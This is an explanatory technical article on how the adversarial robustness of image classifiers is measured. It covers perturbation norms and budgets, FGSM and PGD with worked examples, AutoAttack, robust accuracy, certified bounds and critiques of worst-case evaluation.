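# Attacks used to measure adversarial robustness: PGD, AutoAttack and GAN-based unrestricted attacks

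## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is scored

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input, found by deliberate search, that the classifier gets wrong but a person would label correctly. The search typically starts from an ordinary photograph and changes its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a picture of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after such a change.

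Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps answering correctly while someone searches for adversarial examples. Researchers measure it by attacking the classifier and counting how many of its answers are still correct. Some attacks, including projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack, alter an existing image and keep the change below a fixed size. Others use a generative model to build a new image, with no limit on how much it differs from existing ones. Robustness matters in practice because people have reasons to slip malware or banned images past a filter. It is also of scientific interest. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that machines match or beat people on many recognition tasks but fall far behind them under attack.

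### Classifiers, logits and loss

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one for each grey pixel or three (red, green and blue) for each colour pixel, usually on a scale from 0 for dark to 1 for full brightness. Call the list $x$ and its length $d$. The classifier turns $x$ into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the answer. The softmax function converts logits $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

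$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label $y$. The loss is close to 0 when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards 0.

In the Georgia Tech course *Deep Learning*, Xu works through an example with three classes. A picture of a cat gets the logits 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier wrongly predicts "car", and the loss is $-\ln 0.13$, or about 2.04. If the picture had shown a car, the same logits would have given a loss of 0.14.

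Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Accuracy would be a poor guide for either because, as Xu notes, it is not differentiable. A small change to one pixel rarely changes the answer, but it does change the loss slightly, which shows which way to adjust the pixel. The loss does not always determine whether the answer is right. With three classes, a loss above $\ln 3$ (about 1.10) guarantees a wrong answer and a loss below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) guarantees a right one. Between these values, the result depends on how the other two classes share the remaining probability.

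Most of the measurements use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each 28 × 28 pixels, so $d = 784$. CIFAR-10 contains colour images in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels with three values per pixel, so $d = 3{,}072$. Batra, in *Deep Learning*, lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the input size varies with the model. Sample attack code by the researcher Anish Athalye uses 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers per image.

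### Measuring the size of a change

To limit an attacker to small changes, one has to say how to measure them. A norm is a rule that turns a list of changes $\delta$ into a single size. For $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ the formula is

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \Big( \sum_i |\delta_i|^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

so $l_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes and $l_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length. The $l_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one value, and $l_0$ (a norm only by courtesy) is the number of values that changed at all. Take a grey image of four pixels with the values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and alter it in three ways:

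| Change to the four pixels | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$ | $l_1$ | $l_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, 0, −0.04, 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2 |
| +0.04, +0.04, +0.04, +0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 4 |
| +0.08, 0, 0, 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |

The top two changes are equally large in $l_\infty$, the bottom two are equally large in $l_2$, and the last one is the smallest in $l_0$. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, so their $l_0$ distance can be as little as a third of the number of changed values. They also say that no norm perfectly measures what looks similar to a person.

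The largest change an attack may make is its perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon). In the $l_\infty$ norm, researchers usually state it as a fraction of 255, because an ordinary image file stores each pixel value as an eight-bit whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, lets each value change by at most 8. A value of 100 can therefore become anything from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11, because values can't go below 0.

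*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 in $l_\infty$ and 0.5 in $l_2$, and the ImageNet budget at 4/255 in $l_\infty$. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different changes to an image. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of $l_2$ length 1.74, more than three times the $l_2$ budget. A change of 0.5 to a single value just fits the $l_2$ budget but is about sixteen times the $l_\infty$ budget. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without both the norm and $\epsilon$.

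### Restricted adversarial examples

With a norm in hand the definition is short. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. A point $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k \, g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \lVert z - x \rVert \leq \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d$$

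where $g_k(z)$ is the classifier's score for class $k$. In words: the answer is wrong, the change fits the budget, and every value of $z$ is still a possible pixel value. This is a restricted adversarial example; other names for it are perturbation-based and norm-bounded.

The third condition affects results. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) found that established $l_1$ attacks did not properly account for the pixel range. A version that accounted for the $l_1$ limit and the pixel range together was stronger, and it showed that earlier work had overestimated $l_1$ robustness.

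The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), although Carlini and colleagues trace research on deliberately misleading inputs back to 2004. Szegedy's team chose a wrong label and searched for the change $r$ with the smallest $l_2$ length that would produce it, keeping $x + r$ inside the pixel range. This is a minimum-norm attack: it minimises the change, whereas the definition above accepts any error within a fixed $\epsilon$. The team's attack succeeded on every image they tried, in every network.

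Two of their observations distinguished this effect from ordinary sensitivity to noise. On MNIST, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) brought one small network to 100% error, while random noise of size 0.1 caused it no errors. Five other models also misclassified between 2% and 28.9% of the images built against that network, and for four of the five, this was higher than their error rate on the unaltered training images.

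Szegedy and colleagues suspected blind spots in the networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered the simpler explanation that networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The $l_\infty$ size of the change stays at $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are, but its effect on the score grows with $n$. With 3,072 inputs, weights averaging 0.1 in size and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the score moves by 9.6, more than enough to reverse the order of the logits in the cat example.

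From this reasoning they derived the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes one step:

$$z = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives how fast the loss changes with each pixel value, and taking its sign keeps only the direction of each change. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, which is small enough that people can still read the digits easily, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

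The attack has held up better than the theory behind it. The theory requires an image and its adversarial version to lie on the same linear piece of the network's function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which they did not, and in which the function was less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

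A restricted attack can stand for stickers on an existing stop sign. It cannot stand for a new stop sign, made from scratch in another font and size, that drivers recognise and a classifier does not. That example comes from Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, who dropped the distance limit altogether. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label for an image and $o(x)$ the label people would give it, for images on which people can give one. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any such image with

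$$o(x) \neq f(x)$$

In the same notation, a restricted adversarial example is an image $x$ that lies within $\epsilon$ of some test image $x'$ and satisfies

$$f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)$$

The unrestricted condition is only the end of that line, $o(x) \neq f(x)$, so every restricted adversarial example is also an unrestricted one. The reverse is not true, because the newly made stop sign may be far from every test image. Even an unmodified test photograph meets the unrestricted condition if the classifier gets it wrong.

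Croce and Hein's definition omits $o$ and uses the label $c$ of the original image in place of human judgement about the altered one. The containment therefore holds only while $\epsilon$ is too small to change what a person sees. With an $l_\infty$ budget of 1, the permitted set would include every possible image, and a classifier that correctly answered "dog" for a clear photograph of a dog would count as fooled if the search had started from a cat.

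An image made without a nearby original has no existing label to take, so people have to label it. Song and colleagues used the majority vote of five online workers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which used the same term in the same year, proposed a contest between attackers and defenders on telling birds from bicycles. The contest had a stricter rule, under which an image counted only if all the human judges agreed on what it plainly showed.

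### What the attacker wants and knows

In the scheme of Carlini and colleagues, a full threat model states the attacker's goal and knowledge as well as what the attacker may change. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, which is harder. Running a targeted attack once for each wrong class is also a thorough way to search for any error. In some settings, only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a malware author wants a malicious file to be labeled harmless, but gains nothing if a harmless file is labeled malicious.

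In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and may, for example, only send in images and see the model's outputs, or build misleading images on a substitute model and hope they also fool the target. Usage varies. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, a 2024 survey, calls attacks that query the model "gray-box" and reserves "black-box" for those that rely on a substitute, acknowledging that this departs from the traditional scheme.

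Evaluators mostly assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues also cite a principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They also expect attackers to stay within the limits that the defence's designers set in their claim. If the designers claim robustness to $l_2$ changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an $l_\infty$ size of 0.1 may be worth knowing about, but it refutes the claim only if its $l_2$ length is also within 1.5.

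### Robust accuracy

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. Leaving the image unchanged is also allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right and an attack then finds errors for 30 of those 90. The measured robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate depends on which images the evaluator counts. It is 33% if only the 90 images count as attempts, and 40% if the ten that were wrong from the start also count as attempts and as successes.

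On the RobustBench leaderboard, a CIFAR-10 model published in March 2021 has an accuracy of 92.23% on unaltered images and 66.58% under AutoAttack with an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Adversarial training is the main way to raise accuracy under attack. Each training step first searches for a change to the images that raises the loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. In Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's early trial on MNIST, adversarial training cut the error on images altered with the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%.

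The 66.58% figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Finding the exact value would require ruling out every permitted change to every image, and Croce and colleagues note that for these norms the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for single-layer networks. An attack proves that an image is vulnerable if it produces an error, but a failed attack proves nothing, since a better search might have succeeded. Certified defences provide a lower bound, often a very loose one, by proving that no change within $\epsilon$ alters the answer on a given image. How close an attack's figure is to the true value depends on how good the attack is, and a badly chosen step size or too few iterations can be enough to make a weak classifier look robust.

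## Why robustness is tested with worst-case, loss-maximising attacks

A classifier is robust on an image within a budget $\epsilon$ if no permitted change makes it misclassify the image. A single change that causes an error is enough to disprove robustness, but random testing is a poor way to find one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, so the system will almost always look the same as one that never fails. An attacker doesn't choose changes at random and may need only one that works.

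### Random changes and worst-case changes

A linear classifier shows how far apart the two kinds of change can be. Take the lead of the correct class over its rival, and let it be a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. The budget is 8/255 in $l_\infty$. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, the worst change lowers the lead by

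$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If a coin toss decides whether each value moves up or down by 8/255, most of the effects cancel. The average effect is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

Both changes have the same size in every norm, yet their effects differ by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. If the correct class starts with a lead of 0.1, the worst-case change reduces that lead by almost ten times its size. For a change with random signs to erase the lead, its effect would have to be nearly six standard deviations from the average, which happens about four times in a billion.

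*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, for classifiers of this kind generally, a change in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long in $l_2$ as one in the worst direction to flip the answer. If an attacker can search only a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the factor is $\sqrt{d/m}$. With one per cent of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change ten times the smallest possible, which may still be too faint to see in a complex picture. Searching even a small subspace is therefore much more effective than choosing a direction at random.

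Neural networks show the same gap, even though they aren't linear. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one network design on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested each version with random noise and with attacks. The noise column below gives the share of noisy copies that the network labelled correctly, counting only images it labelled correctly without noise.

| Training | Unaltered images | Uniform noise up to 0.03 | AutoAttack |
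|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| On noisy images | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

All three networks look safe when tested only on noise, and the differences between them look trivial. Training on noise raised the noise score but did nothing against the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same problem on MNIST in 2014. They trained networks with two kinds of random noise, and these still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of fast-gradient-sign images, about as many as a network with no such training. They attribute this to the cancellation in the linear example, where noise with an average of zero has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum.

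### From counting errors to raising a loss

The quantity to measure is then the worst result for each image, averaged over images. Write $S$ for the set of permitted changes and let the bracket equal 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \, \big[ f(x+\delta) \neq y \big] \Big]$$

For a single image, the maximum is 1 if any permitted change causes an error. $R$ is the share of images for which such a change exists, and robust accuracy is $1 - R$. Replacing the maximum with an average over random $\delta$ would give the noise test.

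This measure takes the worst case over changes to each image but averages over images, so it doesn't guarantee robustness on any particular image. A stricter measure would take the maximum over every input the classifier could meet. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain that this is impractical because the search could grow exponentially with the number of pixels, and the searcher would have to know the right label for every input, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn. Staying close to a labelled image keeps the search local and lets the evaluator reuse the label.

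The bracket, like accuracy, is a step function with no useful gradient, so attackers maximise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error. The usual choice is cross-entropy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula, a type of problem that they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

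$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \, L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $L$ is the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues stress that a low value guarantees robustness against every permitted attack, including ones nobody has invented. With cross-entropy, if the true inner maximum for an image is below $\ln 2$, no permitted attack can make the network misclassify it.

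A high cross-entropy loss does not guarantee that the model's answer is wrong. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which the attacker reaches the highest possible loss and still fails. To illustrate with ten classes, suppose the attacker can choose between two permitted changes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight classes 0.10 each. The loss is 2.21, but the answer is still right. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a rival 0.51. The loss is only 0.71, but the answer is wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first change and misses the error.

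Training doesn't have this problem in the same form, because cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is never smaller than the error. Lowering the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the error, but raising that bound need not raise the error. With two classes the mismatch disappears, because any loss above $\ln 2$ means a wrong answer. In logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a model of this kind that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and at $\epsilon = 0.25$ the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

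For more classes, Robey and colleagues recommend maximising the margin by which some wrong class beats the correct one:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \max_{j \neq y} \; \big( s_j(x+\delta) - s_y(x+\delta) \big)$$

where $s_j$ is the logit of class $j$. A positive margin means a wrong answer, so the true maximum settles whether an adversarial example exists, and the margin has gradients to follow. Their attack runs one search per wrong class and keeps the best result. On leading robust CIFAR-10 models it matched AutoAttack. The choice of surrogate thus matters, and the objection from high loss applies to cross-entropy rather than to worst-case testing as such. What no surrogate removes is the difficulty of finding the true maximum. The loss surface of a deep network has many separate peaks, and a search that follows the gradient may stop on the wrong one.

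### Upper and lower bounds

An attack may fail only because its search was weak, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues re-tested published defences with stronger attacks, the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 75% to below 10%, and that of an ImageNet defence fell from 75% to 0%. They call the gap between a model's true weakness and the weakness an attack reveals the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than first reported.

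*PRBench* reports a similar case. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with extra weight on the most harmful of many random changes. It scored 41.79% under ten steps of PGD, 33.45% under twenty and 0.0% under AutoAttack. An evaluator who ran only the ten-step test would have ranked it not far behind the adversarially trained networks.

An attack's software implementation can also weaken it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored attacks by how close each came to the best result achieved by any tested attack, over a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, the PGD variant APGD scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

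A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest methods, starts from the lowest and highest value each pixel may take and computes bounds on every value in the network, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's logit is above the upper bound on every other class's logit, no permitted change can cause an error, and the image counts as certified.

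In the linear example, this calculation shows that the lead can fall by at most 0.96, which is exactly the drop the attacker achieves, so the proof and the attack give the same result for every image. In a deep network, the method treats each intermediate number as if it could reach its extreme regardless of the others. The intervals therefore widen from layer to layer, and many images fail the test even though no adversarial example exists. More exact verifiers divide the problem into smaller cases until they can decide each one, but the time this takes can grow exponentially.

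Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both bounds for the same networks. They first trained a "teacher" adversarially, then a "student" of the same design that learned from the teacher while also keeping its intervals narrow. On CIFAR-10, with an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack (upper bound) | Certified (lower bound) |
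|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. The attack and the verifier both failed to give an answer on the remaining 0.85% of images. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 0% to 41.99%. The "about 0%" is a rough estimate, since Melis and colleagues tried only ten images and the verifier proved none of them robust within a limit of 1,000 seconds. A failed proof is no more conclusive than a failed attack. The teacher may well be more robust than the student, but these results don't prove it. Gaining more certainty about the student also meant losing almost twenty percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

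The two bounds can be checked against each other. If accuracy under attack fell below certified accuracy, the proof or the code would have to contain a mistake. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes this test with AutoAttack at several budgets, and accuracy under attack stayed above certified accuracy each time.

### Rare errors and realistic attackers

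Some researchers accept all of this but still think the worst case is the wrong thing to measure. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) objects that worst-case testing counts a single harmful change as much as a million. A defence that removed most but not all of the adversarial examples around every image would score 0%, the same as no defence. The paper proposes measuring how common harmful changes are. Zhang and colleagues prefer to measure the probability of a correct answer under random changes, arguing that many applications only need to keep the risk acceptably low. Training methods now follow this view too. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) presents one that trades some accuracy under PGD for more accuracy under random changes.

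The probability of an error is a sensible measure for camera noise or a dirty lens, but the rarity of errors offers little protection against an attacker who searches for them. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, argues in a passage under his own name that the images produced by the fast gradient sign method take up zero volume in the space of all images, yet for most undefended models they are very likely to include one that the model gets wrong, and an attacker can produce them at will. Error probability and worst-case error also conflict less in practice than in principle. In the first table above, the adversarially trained network beat the noise-trained one on random noise as well as under attack, though it lost about ten points on unaltered images.

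Another criticism is that real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that nobody could notice, and they found no compelling example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture, because the viewers also want the stream to get through. Spammers create their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

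An attacker needs no skill to submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes this easier, and the loss of accuracy is still large. In *VanillaBench* (2026), 98 robust CIFAR-10 models have an overall accuracy of 87.49% on such images, compared with 99.50% for the best standard model. Part of that gap comes from older or smaller network designs, but the robust models are 7.59 points less accurate than standard models of the same design.

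Whether a defence is worth its drawbacks depends on how often attackers are present. Goodfellow refers to a comparison in which one defence was better than an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That break-even point was calculated using a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack on the defended model would probably raise it.

Carlini and colleagues agree that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum requirement. Someone who can make large changes to an image can usually make small ones too, so a classifier that fails within $\epsilon$ will almost certainly fail in a more realistic setting. The inference is weaker where the attacker cannot set pixel values directly, as with a printed sign photographed from varying distances. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise call the test "necessary but not sufficient" in *Adversarial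 ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They value it mainly for science, because its rules are precise enough to compare methods and measure progress, and the problem is still largely unsolved after a decade of work.

Passing the test, however, is only weak evidence that a classifier will withstand larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues took the MNIST classifier that Mądry's team had trained to withstand $l_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3, which nobody had yet broken within that limit. When they altered only the background around each digit, by as much as they liked, its accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a single line across the image at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the network, and the median number of tries before the classifier made a mistake was six.

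## Projected gradient descent (PGD): how it works and where it fails

PGD is the most widely used method of searching for the permitted change to an image that raises the model's loss the most. The attacker takes small steps that raise the loss, and moves the image back inside the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative, which is how Mądry and colleagues describe it.

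### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step as large as the perturbation budget allows, using only the gradient at the original image. This is often enough to fool undefended networks. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with standard training, and FGSM with an $l_\infty$ budget of 0.3 cut its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports, however, that a deep network's function is nonlinear, especially in the direction of an FGSM step. So a direction that raises the loss at the original image may lower it halfway through the step.

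Networks trained on FGSM images can also learn to resist only FGSM. Mądry and colleagues found that, when the perturbation budget was large, such networks overfitted to the narrow set of images FGSM produces, did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to PGD. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators never to use FGSM as their only attack, and note that its inventors meant it to demonstrate the linearity of networks, not to measure robustness.

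PGD replaces the single long step with many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each. For an $l_\infty$ budget the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the permitted set. In $l_\infty$ the projection treats each pixel value separately. A value more than $\epsilon$ above or below the original goes back to that limit, and a value below 0 or above 1 then goes to 0 or 1. This last operation is called clipping.

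For an $l_2$ budget the attacker divides the gradient $g$ by its length instead of taking its sign:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}\Big)$$

The two kinds of step differ because the norms measure changes differently. The $l_\infty$ norm limits each pixel's change to $\epsilon$ separately, so the attacker changes all pixels by the same amount. The $l_2$ norm limits the combined size of all the changes, so the attacker makes the largest changes to the pixels that affect the loss most. Both kinds of step use only the gradient's direction, not its size.

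If the change is longer than $\epsilon$, the $l_2$ projection scales all of it down to length $\epsilon$. For example, a change of (0.12, −0.05, 0) has length 0.13. With $\epsilon = 0.10$, the attacker multiplies it by 10/13 and gets (0.092, −0.038, 0). Clipping to the pixel range afterwards can't make the change longer than $\epsilon$ again, because it only moves values closer to the originals.

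A targeted version replaces $y$ with the label the attacker wants and steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss for that label.

### Two steps by hand

Take a made-up classifier with two classes and an image of three pixels, $x = (0.50, 0.05, 0.30)$. Let the lead, meaning the correct class's logit minus the other one, be

$$2 - 3x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 + 4\max(0,\; 0.5x_1 + x_3 - 0.6)$$

The last term, like a ReLU, is zero until the quantity inside it becomes positive. With two classes, the loss rises exactly when the lead falls, so the attacker moves each pixel against the slope of the lead. The budget is $\epsilon = 0.10$ in $l_\infty$, the step size is 0.06, and the search starts from the original image.

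**Step 1.** The last term is zero because 0.25 + 0.30 − 0.60 is negative. The slopes of the lead are −3, +2 and −1, so the attack raises pixels 1 and 3 and lowers pixel 2, which gives (0.56, −0.01, 0.36). All three changes are within the budget, but pixel values can't be negative, so clipping raises −0.01 to 0. The lead falls from 0.30 to 0.12.

**Step 2.** The last term is now on, because 0.28 + 0.36 − 0.60 = 0.04. This changes the slopes to −1, +2 and +3, so pixel 3 now moves down instead of up. The step leads to (0.62, −0.06, 0.30). Pixel 1 is now 0.12 above its original value, so the projection moves it back to 0.60. The projection also moves pixel 2 back to −0.05, and clipping then raises it to 0. The image is now (0.60, 0, 0.30) and the lead is −0.10, so the answer is wrong.

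| Image | Pixels | Lead | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.50, 0.05, 0.30) | 0.30 | 0.55 | right |
| PGD, step 1 | (0.56, 0, 0.36) | 0.12 | 0.63 | right |
| PGD, step 2 | (0.60, 0, 0.30) | −0.10 | 0.74 | wrong |
| FGSM | (0.60, 0, 0.40) | 0.20 | 0.60 | right |

FGSM fails here because it raises pixel 3 to 0.40, well past the point where raising it helps. PGD can overshoot too. After step 2, the quantity inside the last term is exactly zero, and common software treats the term as off at that point. A third step would therefore raise pixel 3 to 0.36 again and return the lead to 0.08, so the model would classify the image correctly. A careful attacker checks the image after every step and keeps any misclassified version, even if later steps undo the error.

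### Random starts, restarts and the worst result

Evaluators usually start PGD from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. Carlini and colleagues report that this can reduce the change needed to cause an error by 10%, and that it helps when a network's gradients are misleading near the original image. They also cite prior work that found at least ten random starting points effective. PGD without the random start is almost the same as the earlier basic iterative method, so running both adds little.

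After several runs, the evaluator should combine the results image by image. Suppose a classifier gets all 100 test images right, one run fools it on images 1 to 30, and another fools it on images 21 to 50. Each run alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%. Together they fool it on 50 images, so the right figure is 50%. When the evaluator uses different attacks, an image likewise counts as robust only if all of them fail on it.

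### The 2017 evidence that PGD finds high peaks

PGD's update rule doesn't guarantee that it reaches the highest of the loss surface's many peaks. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks it reached were about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, but their loss values were very similar, with no outliers. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

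They concluded that the starting point matters little, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every attack of this kind. They acknowledged that random starts could have missed an isolated, much higher peak.

Their adversarially trained networks gave these results in 2017. A dash means that they did not report that combination:

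| Attack | MNIST, $\epsilon$ = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

These figures are out of date as a measure of what defences can do, but they still show how the attack's settings affect measured accuracy. On MNIST, more steps and restarts together lowered it by almost four percentage points. This may be partly because forty steps of 0.01, the size used, can move a pixel by at most 0.4. The permitted range is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one end can't reach the other.

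The conjecture has held up fairly well for these networks. Three years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the team's published models and measured robust accuracies of 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10, less than two points below the lowest figures in the table. On other networks, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by tens of points.

### What the path of an attack shows

A PGD run produces a sequence of images, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested whether an evaluator can learn something from that path as well as from the final result. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. It compared three copies of one small network, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at different budgets. The accuracy figures come from 20-step PGD with three restarts.

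| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | PGD, $\epsilon$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon$ = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded single PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. In the two adversarially trained networks, the average loss rose along similar curves to 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at $\epsilon = 0.2$ differed by 60 percentage points. The networks differed more clearly in the step at which they first misclassified an image. The ordinary network mostly failed at the first step. The network trained at $\epsilon = 0.1$ failed at steps throughout the run, while the one trained at $\epsilon = 0.2$ still classified many images correctly after the last step.

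The contrast is less striking than it seems because the loss curves come from attacks at $\epsilon = 0.1$, where the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.28 points and similar curves would be expected. The step of first failure also partly reflects robust accuracy, since it includes the images that never fail.

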